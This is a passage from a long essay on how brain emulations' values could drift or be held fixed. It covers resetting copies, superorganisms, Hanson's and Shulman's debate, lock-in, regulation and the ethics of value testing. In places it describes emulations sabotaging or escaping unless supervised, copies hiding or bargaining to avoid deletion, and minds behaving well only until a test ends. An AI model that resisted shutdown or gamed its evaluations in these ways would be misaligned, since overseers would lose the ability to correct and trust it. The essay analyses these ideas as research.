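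Shulman proposes using the unreliable emulations, under human supervision, to help develop reliable ones. With a hundred times the hardware, a team of trustworthy emulations could do the work of human developers up to a hundred times faster. An untrusted team would be slower, because people would have to check its work for sabotage and stop it from escaping. He still expects a large speedup, which would shorten the delay for anyone willing to wait for a better emulation.

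## Resetting copies to a saved state to hold their values fixed

An owner can preserve an emulation's values by never running any copy of it for long. Shulman describes a method in which the owner saves the emulation's state, starts test copies from it, and puts them through psychological tests and staged situations. If the copies pass, the owner starts working copies from the same saved state, deletes each one after a limited time, and replaces it with a new one, so every copy begins with exactly the values that were tested.

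A bank that vets an emulated clerk in January can keep resetting it to its state at that time, so the clerk who comes to work in December is the same one the bank vetted. The bank can't do this with a human clerk. However thorough the vetting, by December the human has had a year of debts, quarrels and new friends, and the result is out of date.

### How much drift a reset removes

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the values of an emulated contract lawyer wander at random by a typical 0.1 standard deviations in one subjective year. Random steps partly cancel out, so her typical distance from where she began grows with the square root of time. After n years it is

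0.1 × √n

which gives 1 after 100 years and about 3.2 after 1,000. If her firm resets her at the end of every subjective year, a typical copy strays by only 0.1 before the next one starts again from zero.

A large firm would have many copies, and a few of them will stray further than is typical. The table shows how far the most extreme of a million copies would probably stray.

| Time before reset | Typical drift | Largest drift among a million copies |
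|---|---|---|
| One subjective day | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| One subjective week | 0.014 | 0.07 |
| One subjective year | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Ten subjective years | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| No reset for 1,000 years | 3.2 | 15 |

The final figure is far outside the human range, which suggests that a random walk can't describe human values over that long a period. The Dutch survey of adult values implies faster drift at first, nearer 0.2 in a year, but is also consistent with drift levelling off. If it does level off, resets prevent less drift over 1,000 years than the table suggests.

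Resets help most when drift always goes in the same direction, as it would under the faulty learning rule that makes an emulation slightly more ambitious every day. Weekly resets would limit that drift to 0.007 standard deviations, instead of letting it reach 3.65 in ten years, even if nobody discovered that the rule was faulty. But a reset can't correct a flaw already in the saved state.

### Why a copy might accept deletion

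Resets work well only if copies accept deletion, because a copy that doesn't has good reason to hide, bargain or escape as its deletion approaches. In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, an Oxford seminar, Shulman (2010) therefore expects resets to go together with superorganisms, groups whose members accept deletion for shared aims. He compares these groups to social insects and to the cells of a body.

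Some people might accept deletion because of what they believe about survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters is whether a future person is connected to you through things like memory, intention and character, even if that person is not strictly you. On this view, a lawyer who is deleted today loses little if a copy saved last night carries on. Shulman notes that in a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers leaned toward saying that a person would survive a "teletransporter", which destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

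In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers again about the teletransporter and added a question about uploading. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show 35% leaning toward survival in the teletransporter and 40% toward death. When the question was about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 27% leaned toward survival and 54% toward death. People who agreed to a destructive scan would probably come mostly from that 27%, so views like Parfit's should be more common among emulations than among philosophers. However, neither question covers a copy that ends while other copies continue, and someone who calmly accepts a theory of survival in a seminar may still panic when they have five minutes left.

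People devoted to a cause can behave the same way without holding an unusual view of identity. Shulman imagines a soldier who would die for her country, and who might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects. Someone who judges actions only by their results might agree to make way for an emulation that could do more good. Shulman expects the best candidates to combine such values with views about identity and talent for the work.

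### Why competition might favor superorganisms

Copies that accept deletion can do more work on the same hardware. People's output varies with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and they produce nothing while asleep. Shulman suggests saving an emulation's state regularly, finding the moment when it works best, and starting a copy from that moment for each short task. Each copy is deleted when it finishes, which frees the hardware for another. For a longer task, such as a legal case, a firm can have an emulated lawyer read the file, save her state again, and have copies made from that point write the separate parts.

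Shulman thinks resetting copies to a saved state could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Hanson estimates that his day-long "spurs" cost a third to a half as much as workers who go on living.

A saving of that size could drive other workers out of the market. Suppose hardware costs $1 per subjective hour. An emulated lawyer who works 12 hours a day and spends the rest sleeping and seeing friends needs $24 a day, so she must charge at least $2 for each hour of work. Short-lived copies that do nothing but work can cover their costs by charging just over $1. If competition pushes the rate down to $1.20, she earns $14.40 a day and can't pay for her hardware.

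Superorganisms would also find it easier to trust their members. A company that spends heavily on training a better claims assessor needs to limit how many copies go to work, or wages will fall to subsistence and the company will never recover its training costs. Patents and copyright might help, but Shulman expects enormous incentives for piracy, because labor would be such a large share of every business's costs. Assessors who care mainly about themselves might sell copies of their own minds to a rival, while those with tested, shared aims would refrain without a court forcing them to. Deleting each copy after a limited time would keep those aims from diverging.

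Shulman concludes that, at subsistence wages, even a modest advantage could let superorganisms take over an unregulated market. A country could ban them, but he expects it would then fall behind rivals that allowed them, both economically and militarily.

His most extreme example is a contest between two powers, one populated by a superorganism and the other by individuals who care mainly about themselves. Whichever strikes first destroys the other, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Each individual therefore faces a 90% chance of death if their side attacks. For the superorganism, the same losses are no worse than everyday deletion and replacement, because it can use the spoils of war to build new hardware. It would regain its former numbers after 3.3 doublings, which would take about 3.3 months if it doubles monthly or 3.3 years if it doubles yearly.

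The example may exaggerate the difference between the two sides. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to archive themselves every five subjective minutes, so even selfish individuals could keep backups out of range. Those who regarded a restored backup as themselves would then face much less than a 90% chance of death. He also expects emulations who don't fear death to fear the destruction of war. A superorganism reduced to a tenth of its size would be an easy target for any third power. The example still shows that a government staffed by replaceable copies might accept losses that would bring down a government of individuals.

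### Hanson's objections about learning

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, objects that a lineage of brief copies of one central emulation would innovate much less. When a copy ends after an hour, whatever it noticed in that hour is lost. If the contract lawyer's copies each write one clause and stop, none will learn which clauses cause disputes five years later. Hanson's own estimates for spurs include the same drawback, since using spurs saves money but gives up the chance to learn from their tasks.

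This objection matters for value stability because some copy must run for longer in order to learn. Suppose the firm lets one copy study new law for a month every year and then uses it as the next template. In the illustration above, the template would experience about 83 years of study over a thousand years and typically drift by 0.9 standard deviations. That is far less than 3.2 but no longer close to zero. Studying half as much would reduce the drift only to 0.65.

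Testing each new template can reduce drift further, depending on which earlier template the firm compares it with. If each update may differ from the previous template by up to 0.05, 100 updates in the same direction can add up to a change of 5, whereas requiring every update to stay within 0.05 of the original limits the total change to 0.05. The firm therefore has good reason to keep the first saved state as well as the latest one.

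Hanson also points out that copies given different tasks adapt in different ways, and that there may be no easy way to merge them into a single mind that keeps everything they've learned. One copy of a lawyer might spend years on shipping and another on patents. A template that is reasonably good at both will lose to specialists in each. *What fully automated firms will look like* treats merging as one of the great advantages of digital workers, but the essay is about companies staffed by AI, not emulations, whose skills are spread across connections that nobody designed.

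A firm could avoid the difficulty of merging copies by keeping a separate template for each specialty. If each specialist trains for five subjective years, their values will end up about 0.22 standard deviations from the original lawyer's and 0.32 from one another's. The firm can then reset each specialist to its template as often as it likes. Values within the lineage become less uniform, but the differences stop growing once training ends.

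Hanson's point that values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind is more troublesome for anyone updating a template. He takes Shulman to be assuming that a mind's values could fit in a small file, which could be the same in every part of a large system. A simple reset avoids this problem because it copies the whole mind, so no one needs to know which parts are values. But a firm that wants a lawyer with this year's knowledge and last year's values would have to separate the two.

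He adds that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so pushing them further toward a "borg" ideal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. That is a reasonable presumption, but evolution has never acted on teams of exact copies, so the first people to try making such teams more loyal may find some easy gains.

### Hanson's objections about size

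Hanson's other objections concern how large a group with shared values would become, rather than the reset itself. He argues that property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the gains that Shulman attributes to superorganisms, at a lower cost. An emulation could agree before copying itself that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers lived with a similar risk for thousands of years, because they could starve if their land didn't produce enough. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop members of other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and applying those rights among copies of the same person would cost little more.

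This weakens the case for superorganisms but strengthens the case for resets. If a lawyer can sign a contract under which each copy ends after a day, her firm can hold her values fixed without finding someone devoted to the lineage. Hanson says such contracts would still favor people who accept them peacefully, but would need much less selection than total loyalty would.

A contract can't completely replace shared aims. It can settle when a copy ends, but a copy with one day to live has no future earnings to lose if it cheats. Its employer would have to punish its lineage instead, which deters the copy only if it cares about its siblings. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that copies of one human brain could come into conflict because each would want its own happiness.

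Hanson's broadest objection is that, in both nature and business, small units share values strongly and large ones much less. The parts of a single brain share values more than the members of a family or species do, and a team or firm shares more than a nation does. Even perfectly matched values don't guarantee good coordination. If sharing values became easier, he would expect somewhat larger groups, not a single worldwide one.

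Bodies do not fit this pattern neatly. A human body contains roughly 30 trillion cells, and nearly all of them work for the body and die without contributing to the next generation. This is possible partly because they all descend from a single fertilized egg. Every new body starts from one cell, much as every new copy of the lawyer starts from one saved state, so most of the mutations that build up in a body are not passed on. Much of Hanson's evidence comes from families and firms, which have no similar way of starting over.

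Bodies have never merged into one enormous body. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk about a world with many competing AI systems, gives the example of plankton, which compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single "uber-plankton" has replaced the others. The talk attributes this to diminishing returns, to limited energy, which forces organisms to specialize, and to frequency-dependent selection. Under frequency-dependent selection, a successful type becomes less successful as it spreads, because everything else gains by adapting to exploit or resist it. A lineage of a billion identical lawyers would be vulnerable for the same reason, since an opponent who found an argument that fooled one of them could use it on all the others.

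According to the talk, its reasoning might fail if agents could merge, or if one became stronger than all the others combined. Otherwise, nature's record supports Hanson on whether one group could cover the world, but it gives less reason to doubt that a single lineage could have an enormous number of members with the same values. In a note added to his post, Hanson accepts that many workers copied from one intensely trained emulation would find it easier to agree on values and could coordinate a bit better.

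### Stable values can be bad ones

Resetting copies preserves cruelty as well as kindness. If the saved lawyer despises biological humans, her copies will still despise them a thousand subjective years later, because each copy will be reset before anyone can change her mind. A template chosen at random from the Americans of 1958 would very probably have disapproved of interracial marriage, and a society that kept resetting to it would never have come to accept such marriages as Americans later did.

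Testing doesn't solve this, because the people who run the tests decide what counts as passing. A government might thoroughly test its police copies for loyalty to the government but never check how they treat prisoners. Shulman points out that copies of one saved state could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force, with enough copies to assign one to every resident. They could protect a liberal democratic constitution or maintain what he calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Dictators have often fallen because their soldiers refused to shoot. Emulated soldiers reset each morning to a state in which they had already agreed to shoot would be much less likely to refuse.

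The method is also morally troubling. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and emulations are human minds. A lineage that reset a million workers every subjective day would end 365 million copies in a subjective year. People who see each ending as a death will find this horrifying, though those who see it as mere forgetting may not mind.

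Resets also don't stop selection. They can bring the second term of the Price equation, which covers change within lines of descent, close to zero. The first term remains, because lineages with different fixed values can still grow at different rates. Suppose the members of two superorganisms never change their values, but one superorganism spends 5% of its income on looking after biological humans and therefore grows 95% as fast as the other. If they start out equal, the faster-growing one will outnumber the other two to one after it has doubled 20 times, and 32 to one after 100 doublings. Twenty doublings is Hanson's rough guess for the whole emulation era, so selection between fixed lineages might have little effect before the era ended. However, a 50% difference in growth would produce a ratio of about 1,000 to one in the same time.

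Competition would also tempt lineages to stop resetting to the same template. A lineage that refused every risky but profitable edit might keep its values unchanged but go bankrupt. Shulman therefore thinks superorganisms would want to join in a single world authority if they could. He also suggests that humans select, test and raise the earliest emulations carefully, because such an authority might preserve whatever values those emulations have.

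### How long a saved state could last

Karnofsky argued in 2021 that a society of digital people might become stable for billions of years, but admitted in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* that this part of the argument was "pretty hand-wavy". Karnofsky pointed to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later made a much fuller case with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in*. They call values locked in when powerful actors might once have adopted many different values but are now very unlikely to adopt any outside a much smaller set.

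They are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, but they include brain emulation as one way to store values. Writing let the Bible's authors influence the world for thousands of years, but nobody can ask them about a dilemma they never considered, as one could ask a saved emulation.

Storing a saved state would be the easy part. If a computer keeps three copies of every bit and regularly restores any copy that disagrees with the other two, an error survives only when two copies fail between the same two checks. If each copy has a one in a million chance of failing in that time, the chance of this is about three in a trillion for each bit. With five copies, it falls to about one in 100 quadrillion. These figures assume that failures are independent, so the copies also need to be far enough apart that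 one earthquake can't destroy them all.

Using the stored values is harder because the world will have changed since the emulation was saved. Suppose a government asks an emulation saved a thousand years earlier whether a mind made by merging two people should have one vote or two. The emulation must first learn what such a mind is, and the explanation may sway its answer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several copies, briefing each one differently, and having them discuss the question. If the answer depends on the order in which they heard the arguments, it isn't determined by the original values alone.

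Majority votes can also reduce random drift among copies that have to run for longer. If 100 copies have each drifted independently by 0.1 standard deviations, their average will be about 0.01 standard deviations from the starting point. Voting doesn't help if the same experience has pushed all the copies in the same direction, so a freshly reset copy is still needed to check the result.

An institution that feared drift even more could refuse to consider unsettling ideas, or halt philosophy and technology. That would make it very stable, but a superorganism with rivals would have to keep developing new technology to compete. For its longest periods of stability, *AGI and Lock-in* therefore assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Without such dominance, a lineage that preserves its values through copying might still not survive.

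Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to. They are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, and they give at least a 20% chance that a trillion years is feasible. These estimates are about what is possible, and much less about whether anyone would choose it. They also expect purpose-built AI to hold values more reliably than emulations would, because humans want things for themselves and drift for many unnecessary reasons.

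History offers only limited guidance, because past rulers had to rely on people who aged, died and changed their minds. Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, such as coups, revolutions and invasions. A ruler with an army of reset copies would have much less to fear from a coup, but could still lose a war to another ruler with a similar army.

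## Laws and institutions that could steer selection

Resetting copies can keep each lineage's values fixed, but a ruthless lineage could still outgrow a kind one. Laws might prevent this, because taxes and property rules help determine which emulations can afford to make copies. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom argues that a government could steer selection this way, but only if it had no rivals.

### Bostrom's case for a world authority

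Bostrom considers whether a society could keep nonstop workers from crowding out everyone else by preventing such workers from ever existing. But some people alive today would already qualify, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

A government could instead tax nonstop workers and subsidize the violinist who takes her evenings off. In the earlier example, if a tax cut the nonstop workers' growth advantage from 10% a week to 1%, they would take 13 years instead of 16 months to become half the population. A tax that removed the advantage would stop their share from growing. Bostrom prefers taxes to bans because a tax still lets people use the more efficient methods where they bring the largest gains.

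People who value violin playing could also fund it themselves, without government help. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough. The nonstop workers would be richer, and might rob the violinists or lobby for laws that favor themselves. The violinists might also stop caring about music. And if a million people want violinists to exist in a thousand years, each can leave the expense to the others, so nobody pays.

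Finally, Bostrom argues that a country that taxes its most productive workers will grow more slowly than one that doesn't, so selection will start to act on countries instead of lineages. Rulers who see this coming may drop the tax even before a rival overtakes them. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforce. Bostrom accepts that creating one might increase the risk of permanent worldwide oppression.

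### Would anything less than a singleton work?

Since a stable alliance counts as a singleton, a treaty that every major power reliably keeps would satisfy Bostrom, at least on the matters it covers. But such a treaty might not last. Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but North Korea left it and built bombs. Breaking a treaty on copying might make a country's economy outgrow everyone else's, which North Korea's bombs did not do. Suppose the members let their emulation economies double once a year, while a country with a thousandth of the world's hardware secretly doubles its own every month. It would match the rest of the world combined in about 11 months.

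Slower growth would make cheating easier to catch. If nobody could double faster than once a year, and members limited themselves to doubling every two years, the same cheat would take 20 years. Inspectors would have plenty of time to notice the extra power stations.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that rivals could build "treaty bots", AI systems committed to enforcing an agreement. Superorganisms might also be able to enforce one. To guard against hidden tricks, the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side could inspect it. Bostrom and Shulman are less sure that AI would help rivals agree on terms.

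Even without a treaty, a country with a large lead could regulate for a while and stay ahead. The table shows how many times an unregulated rival's economy would have to double before it caught up.

| Country's starting size | Rules slow its growth by 5% | By 20% | By 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the rival | 32 doublings | 8 | 3 |
| 10 times the rival | 66 | 17 | 7 |
| 100 times the rival | 133 | 33 | 13 |

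If the emulation era lasts about 20 doublings, as Hanson guesses, a country with a tenfold lead would stay ahead of its rivals throughout if its rules slowed its growth by 5%, but not if they slowed it by 20%. If growth were slower everywhere, rivals would take more calendar years to catch up, but the same number of doublings. A complete ban on emulations would give up the most growth. According to Reason, an emulation economy that doubled every month, as Hanson describes, would be thousands to perhaps billions of times larger than the human one within two years.

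How much the rules slow growth depends on what they protect. If Hanson is right that breaks and friendships make workers more productive, protecting those would slow growth only a little, while protecting an evening of violin practice might slow it more.

A country that falls behind may also survive. Bostrom describes how less efficient types could survive a war over resources by joining the winning side early, if allies could bind themselves permanently, perhaps by scanning one another's minds. He would still call it a disaster if these types ended up with a tiny share of the world, because most resources would go to drudgery. So his argument for a singleton is fairly strong as a way to shape most of the future, but much weaker as a way to preserve one community of violinists.

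### Rules for scanning, copying and editing

A government could start by regulating who is scanned. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that scanning one brain and copying it many times would probably take fewer resources than scanning many brains, so employers have a reason to use few originals. If a law made employers draw evenly from the most productive 1% of humanity instead of scanning only the top 300 people, the shift in values in the earlier illustration would fall from 1.1 standard deviations to about 0.5. A lottery among volunteers would remove the shift, except for any due to differences between volunteers and everyone else.

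*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends that the first person scanned be of a suitable age and free of brain injury and mental disorders. These criteria would help avoid a malfunctioning emulation, but they reveal little about how the person would treat others. Stalin, for example, might well have met all three. Roger Dearnaley cites him in the essay *3. Uploading* to warn against assuming that an upload with human values will be good for humanity.

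Careful scanning sets only the starting mix of values, so a government would also need to limit copying to preserve it. If the law made every lineage grow at the same rate, the number of successors would no longer depend on values, and the selection term in the Price equation would be zero. The limit would have to apply to a lineage's total hardware rather than its number of copies, or lineages would get around it by running their copies faster. The law would also have to ban lineages from selling their quotas, because the nonstop workers, who gain most from an extra copy, would otherwise buy up everyone else's.

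Dearnaley wants restrictions on speed and upgrades too, so that uploads don't outcompete biological humans. Where the law allowed these advantages, it could attach conditions such as close supervision or loss of mental privacy. He thinks enforcement would require a legal system run by trustworthy AI smarter than any upload, and nobody knows how to build one.

Limits on copying don't prevent the drift described by the second term of the Price equation, because an emulation that never copies itself can still be edited. Licenses for editing could help limit that drift. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an emulation's earlier saved state watch the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. Bostrom's 2004 paper describes a similar "safety pact", in which you appoint trusted friends, or a copy of yourself, to reverse a change within a set time.

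Someone other than the edited emulation needs to hold the veto, because an edit can remove the wish to undo it. If the claims assessor edits out her guilt, she may feel better and see no reason to want it back. Her earlier self could watch her deny a few widows' claims and decide that the guilt should be restored. The veto would work best against sudden changes, since a short trial would miss slow ones like those caused by the faulty learning rule.

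### Votes and incomes

Emulations could use elections to repeal any of these rules. In a city of 1,000 lineages with 100 copies each, where every copy has a vote, one lineage that opposes the copying limit could expand to 200,000 copies and hold two-thirds of the votes. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds to support any cause, a democracy must either regulate the creation of such minds or give up one person, one vote.

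Dearnaley proposes one vote per original biological person, shared by all her copies and by her if she survives the scan. Copying would then bring no political power, so the fastest-growing lineage couldn't use its numbers to repeal the other rules. The proposal wouldn't slow copying for profit.

Giving all copies of a person one shared vote has some awkward results. The bridge engineer and her copy, who may disagree about nearly everything after 27 years apart, would have to agree on how to use theirs. And if employers scan only 1,000 people, their trillions of copies would have 1,000 votes in total, while biological humans would have billions. In the discussion under his essay, Dearnaley argues that even a few highly disaffected people with the skill to cause massive damage are too dangerous for a high-tech society. That seems a good argument against giving trillions of skilled emulations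 almost no say. Another participant suggested that troublemakers could be powered down or copied less often, but a government that did this would be selecting for obedience.

Dearnaley would also divide human rights and moral worth among the copies. A vote can be divided among a million copies, but it's hard to see how a right not to be tortured could be. Bostrom and Shulman handle this better. They propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came to exist. The law could still limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies.

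A minimum income has a similar problem. If a government guaranteed each emulation $10 a year for hardware and energy, a million emulations would cost it $10 million a year. After the population doubled 20 times, the cost would be about $10 trillion a year. Bostrom argues that unlimited copying would bankrupt any such program, because even a civilization expanding into space at the speed of light could not keep doubling its resources to match the population.

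The government could instead pay each lineage a fixed sum, regardless of how many copies it made. The violinist could then always afford to run at least one copy of herself. Her share of the population would still shrink if others used their earnings to multiply, so the payment would prevent extinction without stopping selection.

### If copies can be stolen

Rules that keep wages above subsistence also make stolen emulations more valuable. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson imagines that an emulation costs $10 a year to run and earns $100. Someone who hid 1,000 stolen copies in a private computer could make $90,000 a year. If wages were $12, the same crime would bring in only $2,000. Hanson considers it much safer to let wages fall to near subsistence than to search every object that might contain a computer. He told Gizmodo that a high minimum wage might need draconian enforcement.

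Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue more generally in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, and more likely to destabilize world politics if thieves can easily take it. Computing time matters so much because it can be used directly to run emulated people. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker who killed a country's human population would destroy its economy, but one who replaced its emulations and left the hardware intact could take over its production.

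Theft of emulations would undermine nearly every rule described so far, because thieves would ignore the copying quota and edit without a license. They would also select among the stolen minds, making more copies of those that worked best under threat or were least likely to call for help. The values of this hidden population could drift quickly even if those of the registered population stayed stable for centuries.

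Eckersley and Sandberg think open emulation technology would be safer if the computers can be kept secure, but perhaps more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favor openness because some arguments suggest that good security is possible.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest sending digital inspectors into private computers. An inspector could examine everything, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then forget everything it had seen. *Secure homes for digital people* (Christiano 2021) describes protecting the emulation itself by changing its code so that even someone who steals it can't copy it, rewind it or control its surroundings without permission. With current cryptography, this would be very expensive. Christiano expects the cost to fall far enough for some digital people, but probably not for all. At subsistence wages, emulations who paid for protection would lose work to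 those who didn't, so a government might have to require it or pay for it.

### What the rules could do to emulations

Inspections, tests and vetoes would all be imposed on beings who may deserve moral consideration. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, explore this concern through a fictional emulation, Emma, whom a company builds in 2080 by combining brain scans from thousands of volunteers. Her mind is incoherent at first, and engineers adjust it for millions of subjective years until she can think clearly. They then test her values, for example by letting her believe she has escaped. Whenever she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory and alter her. Copies of Emma go through about 10 billion more subjective years of testing before the company releases her for general use.

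Bradley and Saad argue that the company plausibly wrongs Emma by creating, destroying, deceiving, brainwashing, spying on, exploiting, confining and stunting her, by making her suffer, and by giving her no political voice. To justify its project, the company would have to answer all ten charges and show that it had not overlooked some other harm, perhaps one humans can't experience.

Deception is especially hard to avoid when testing an emulation's values, because an emulation that knows it is being tested can behave well until the test is over. A law that required emulations to pass such a test before anyone copied them would probably mean lying to them, perhaps for years.

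The company might reply that it gives Emma enough pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's answer that getting a colleague a pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. A good life for one copy also can't compensate another that has already been deleted.

Another defense is that a less scrupulous company would otherwise get there first. But if every company reasons this way, they create the race they each fear. A singleton or an effective treaty would remove this excuse.

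Consent is a more promising answer for the emulations discussed here than for Emma. Bradley and Saad object that she can't agree in advance to the process that forms her mind, but a faithful copy of one adult starts with a mind already formed and remembers agreeing to the scan. People also volunteer for psychology experiments knowing that the researchers may mislead them. However, *Uploading Brain into Computer* asks whether a contract signed only by the original person would bind an emulation, and whether it would be ethical to end an emulation that no longer wanted to work. A copy who changes her mind on the second day should surely be able to withdraw, even if her original couldn't imagine wanting to.

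Selection makes consent less reliable. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant person could copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all freely agreed to the terms. If a government accepted consent as sufficient, it would reward the people most willing to give it.

Bradley and Saad argue that even if we doubt that emulations are conscious, a 1% chance that Emma has interests like a human's would leave the company with a great deal to justify. The last stage of her testing involves the equivalent of 10 billion years of human experience, and 1% of that is 100 million years.

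Saving copies instead of deleting them might reduce the harm. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the early states of potentially dangerous AIs, so that people could compensate them once strict safety measures were no longer necessary. People could do the same for emulations that failed a test. Bradley and Saad are more skeptical about backups, because it's unclear when to make them and what would stop someone from eventually destroying them. The promise of compensation would also depend on a later government still caring about keeping it.

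Bradley and Saad tentatively propose a worldwide moratorium on advanced emulations and AI until there is an adequate plan for making them safe and treating them well. If that proves unrealistic, they suggest measures such as legal protections and a tax that rises with the signs that a system has moral interests and with how badly its owner treats it. The tax would also affect selection by making coerced workers less profitable to copy. But a country that adopted it alone would face the disadvantage Bostrom describes.

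Some ways of steering selection involve much less mistreatment than others. A government can tax nonstop work, limit each lineage's hardware and choose whom to scan by lottery without deceiving or altering anyone. It could then reserve secret tests of values for emulations who would command armies or police, where a mistake would be most dangerous.

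## Whether changed values would be a loss

Taxes on nonstop work and limits on copying would slow an economy down, so they make sense only if the change in values they prevent would be bad. The size and speed of a change don't determine whether it is bad. Edits that raised the claims assessor's concern for claimants by three standard deviations would be as large a change as edits that lowered it by the same amount, but few claimants would object to the increase. Brazil abolished slavery in 1888. If Brazilians had turned against it a century earlier, their values would have changed faster and the country would have been better off.

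Speed still matters to the people who live through a change. When values drift over 300 years, the people who would have hated the result die before they see it, but humans living alongside fast emulations might see that much change within months. This is a good reason to want bad changes to come slowly, but it doesn't help anyone decide which changes are bad.

### Hanson's advice to anyone tempted to disown their descendants

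In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson compares people horrified by an emulated future to parents thinking of disowning a child for, say, refusing to fight in a war or working for a cigarette company. He thinks such parents should first ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their core values, or only an opinion they picked up in support of something deeper.

An emulation that calmly accepts the deletion of a copy may still value life as much as before and have changed only its beliefs about survival. That possibility can make it seem less alien.

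Hanson adds that foragers often criticized nearby farmers, and that farmers likewise criticized industrial culture. Many must have been tempted to disown descendants who adopted the new way of life, and we would advise them to look closely at those descendants' lives first. He asks us to do the same, and learn what typical members of the new era enjoy, what they take pride in, and what they dislike about our era. He also thinks a new era might contain far more beings who consider their lives worth living, and be better at preventing the extinction of civilization. But Hanson writes "I cannot confidently say you are wrong" to anyone who studies all this and still rejects the new era.

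*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* argues that we should accept changes in digital minds' values if they are roughly similar in style and degree to those biological humans would have made, even if digital minds get there much sooner. This is an argument for equal treatment, since most people don't think they are entitled to control what their descendants in the year 3000 care about, and so would need a special reason to control emulations who reach the same values in a year.

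Hanson has also blamed such disputes on "moral arrogance", meaning that at least one generation overestimates its ability to know what is best. Peter McCluskey (2005), in *Truth and Human Nature*, agrees that this explains some of the disagreement. It can't explain all of it, because two generations that didn't overestimate their own wisdom could still want different things from the same resources.

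Hanson's standard is hard to apply because it needs a time limit. Biological humans might drift almost any distance given enough time, so "what humans would have done" rules out very little without a deadline. If we match subjective years, the standard allows an emulation era of 1,700 subjective years as much change as humans would have made by about the year 3700, but if we match calendar years, it allows less than two years' worth. Hanson clearly means something closer to the first, but nobody can observe what humans would have come to value by 3700.

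Treating emulations and ordinary human descendants equally could also lead to more control over both. Joe Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* reconstructs a related criticism by Hanson, that people fear future AIs much more than future humans without good reason. Carlsmith separates the fear that AIs will kill people and take their property from the fear that they will pursue values that leave the future worth almost nothing. Both fears apply to emulations too. If ordinary human descendants would also drift until their world was worthless by our standards, someone who cared about that could consistently conclude that both kinds of descendants need steering.

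### Being fitter is not being better

The people who now judge that farming and industry turned out well grew up with the values that farming and industry produced, so their judgment may be weak evidence that changes which look terrible beforehand usually turn out well. Skeletons suggest that early farmers were often shorter and less healthy than foragers, so the foragers' complaints may have been fair for a very long time.

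Bostrom argues against the broader idea that evolution can be trusted to keep improving things, which he calls the Panglossian view. If life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it arose before intelligence evolved, intelligent observers would exist only on the remaining planets, and they would all still find a long record of success in their planet's history. Our own record is therefore poor evidence that progress was inevitable. Even if it was, new conditions might reward quite different traits than past conditions did.

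He also warns against assuming that the winner of a competition deserved to win. If a plague killed every mammal on Earth, it would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that a good outcome. Likewise, if one lineage of emulations outgrows all the others, that shows it is good at growing but not that it deserved to win.

Bostrom's worst case is a society in which uploads have handed over so many mental tasks to specialized modules that no conscious being is left. It might have enormous wealth and structures more intricate than any human brain, but nobody would benefit. Bostrom objects to the absence of experience, not to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. Hanson advises considering a new era from its residents' point of view, and by that standard this society would clearly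 be a loss, because its residents would have no point of view.

The answer is less clear if the workers are conscious but do little except work. Bostrom (2017), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, warns against imagining how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our families again. How the worker feels matters more. If she enjoys every hour, someone who thinks only pleasure has value would see little loss, while someone who values friendship and music for their own sake would see a great one. Studying her life more closely wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they could agree on every fact about it.

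Shulman fears that competition, by forcing risky edits on emulations, could eventually produce a population that earlier generations would have considered "utterly devoid of value". He counts earlier emulations, not only biological humans, among those generations. He also worries that competing space colonizers might evolve to use almost all the resources they reach to colonize faster, leaving very little for lives worth living.

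An earlier generation's disgust is weak evidence of a loss by itself, since some foragers would surely have been disgusted by an office. Shulman's case is stronger because competition drives the change. Each lineage adopts the risky edit because its rivals will, so they could all end up with a result that none of them wanted.

### Human extinction on a ten-point scale

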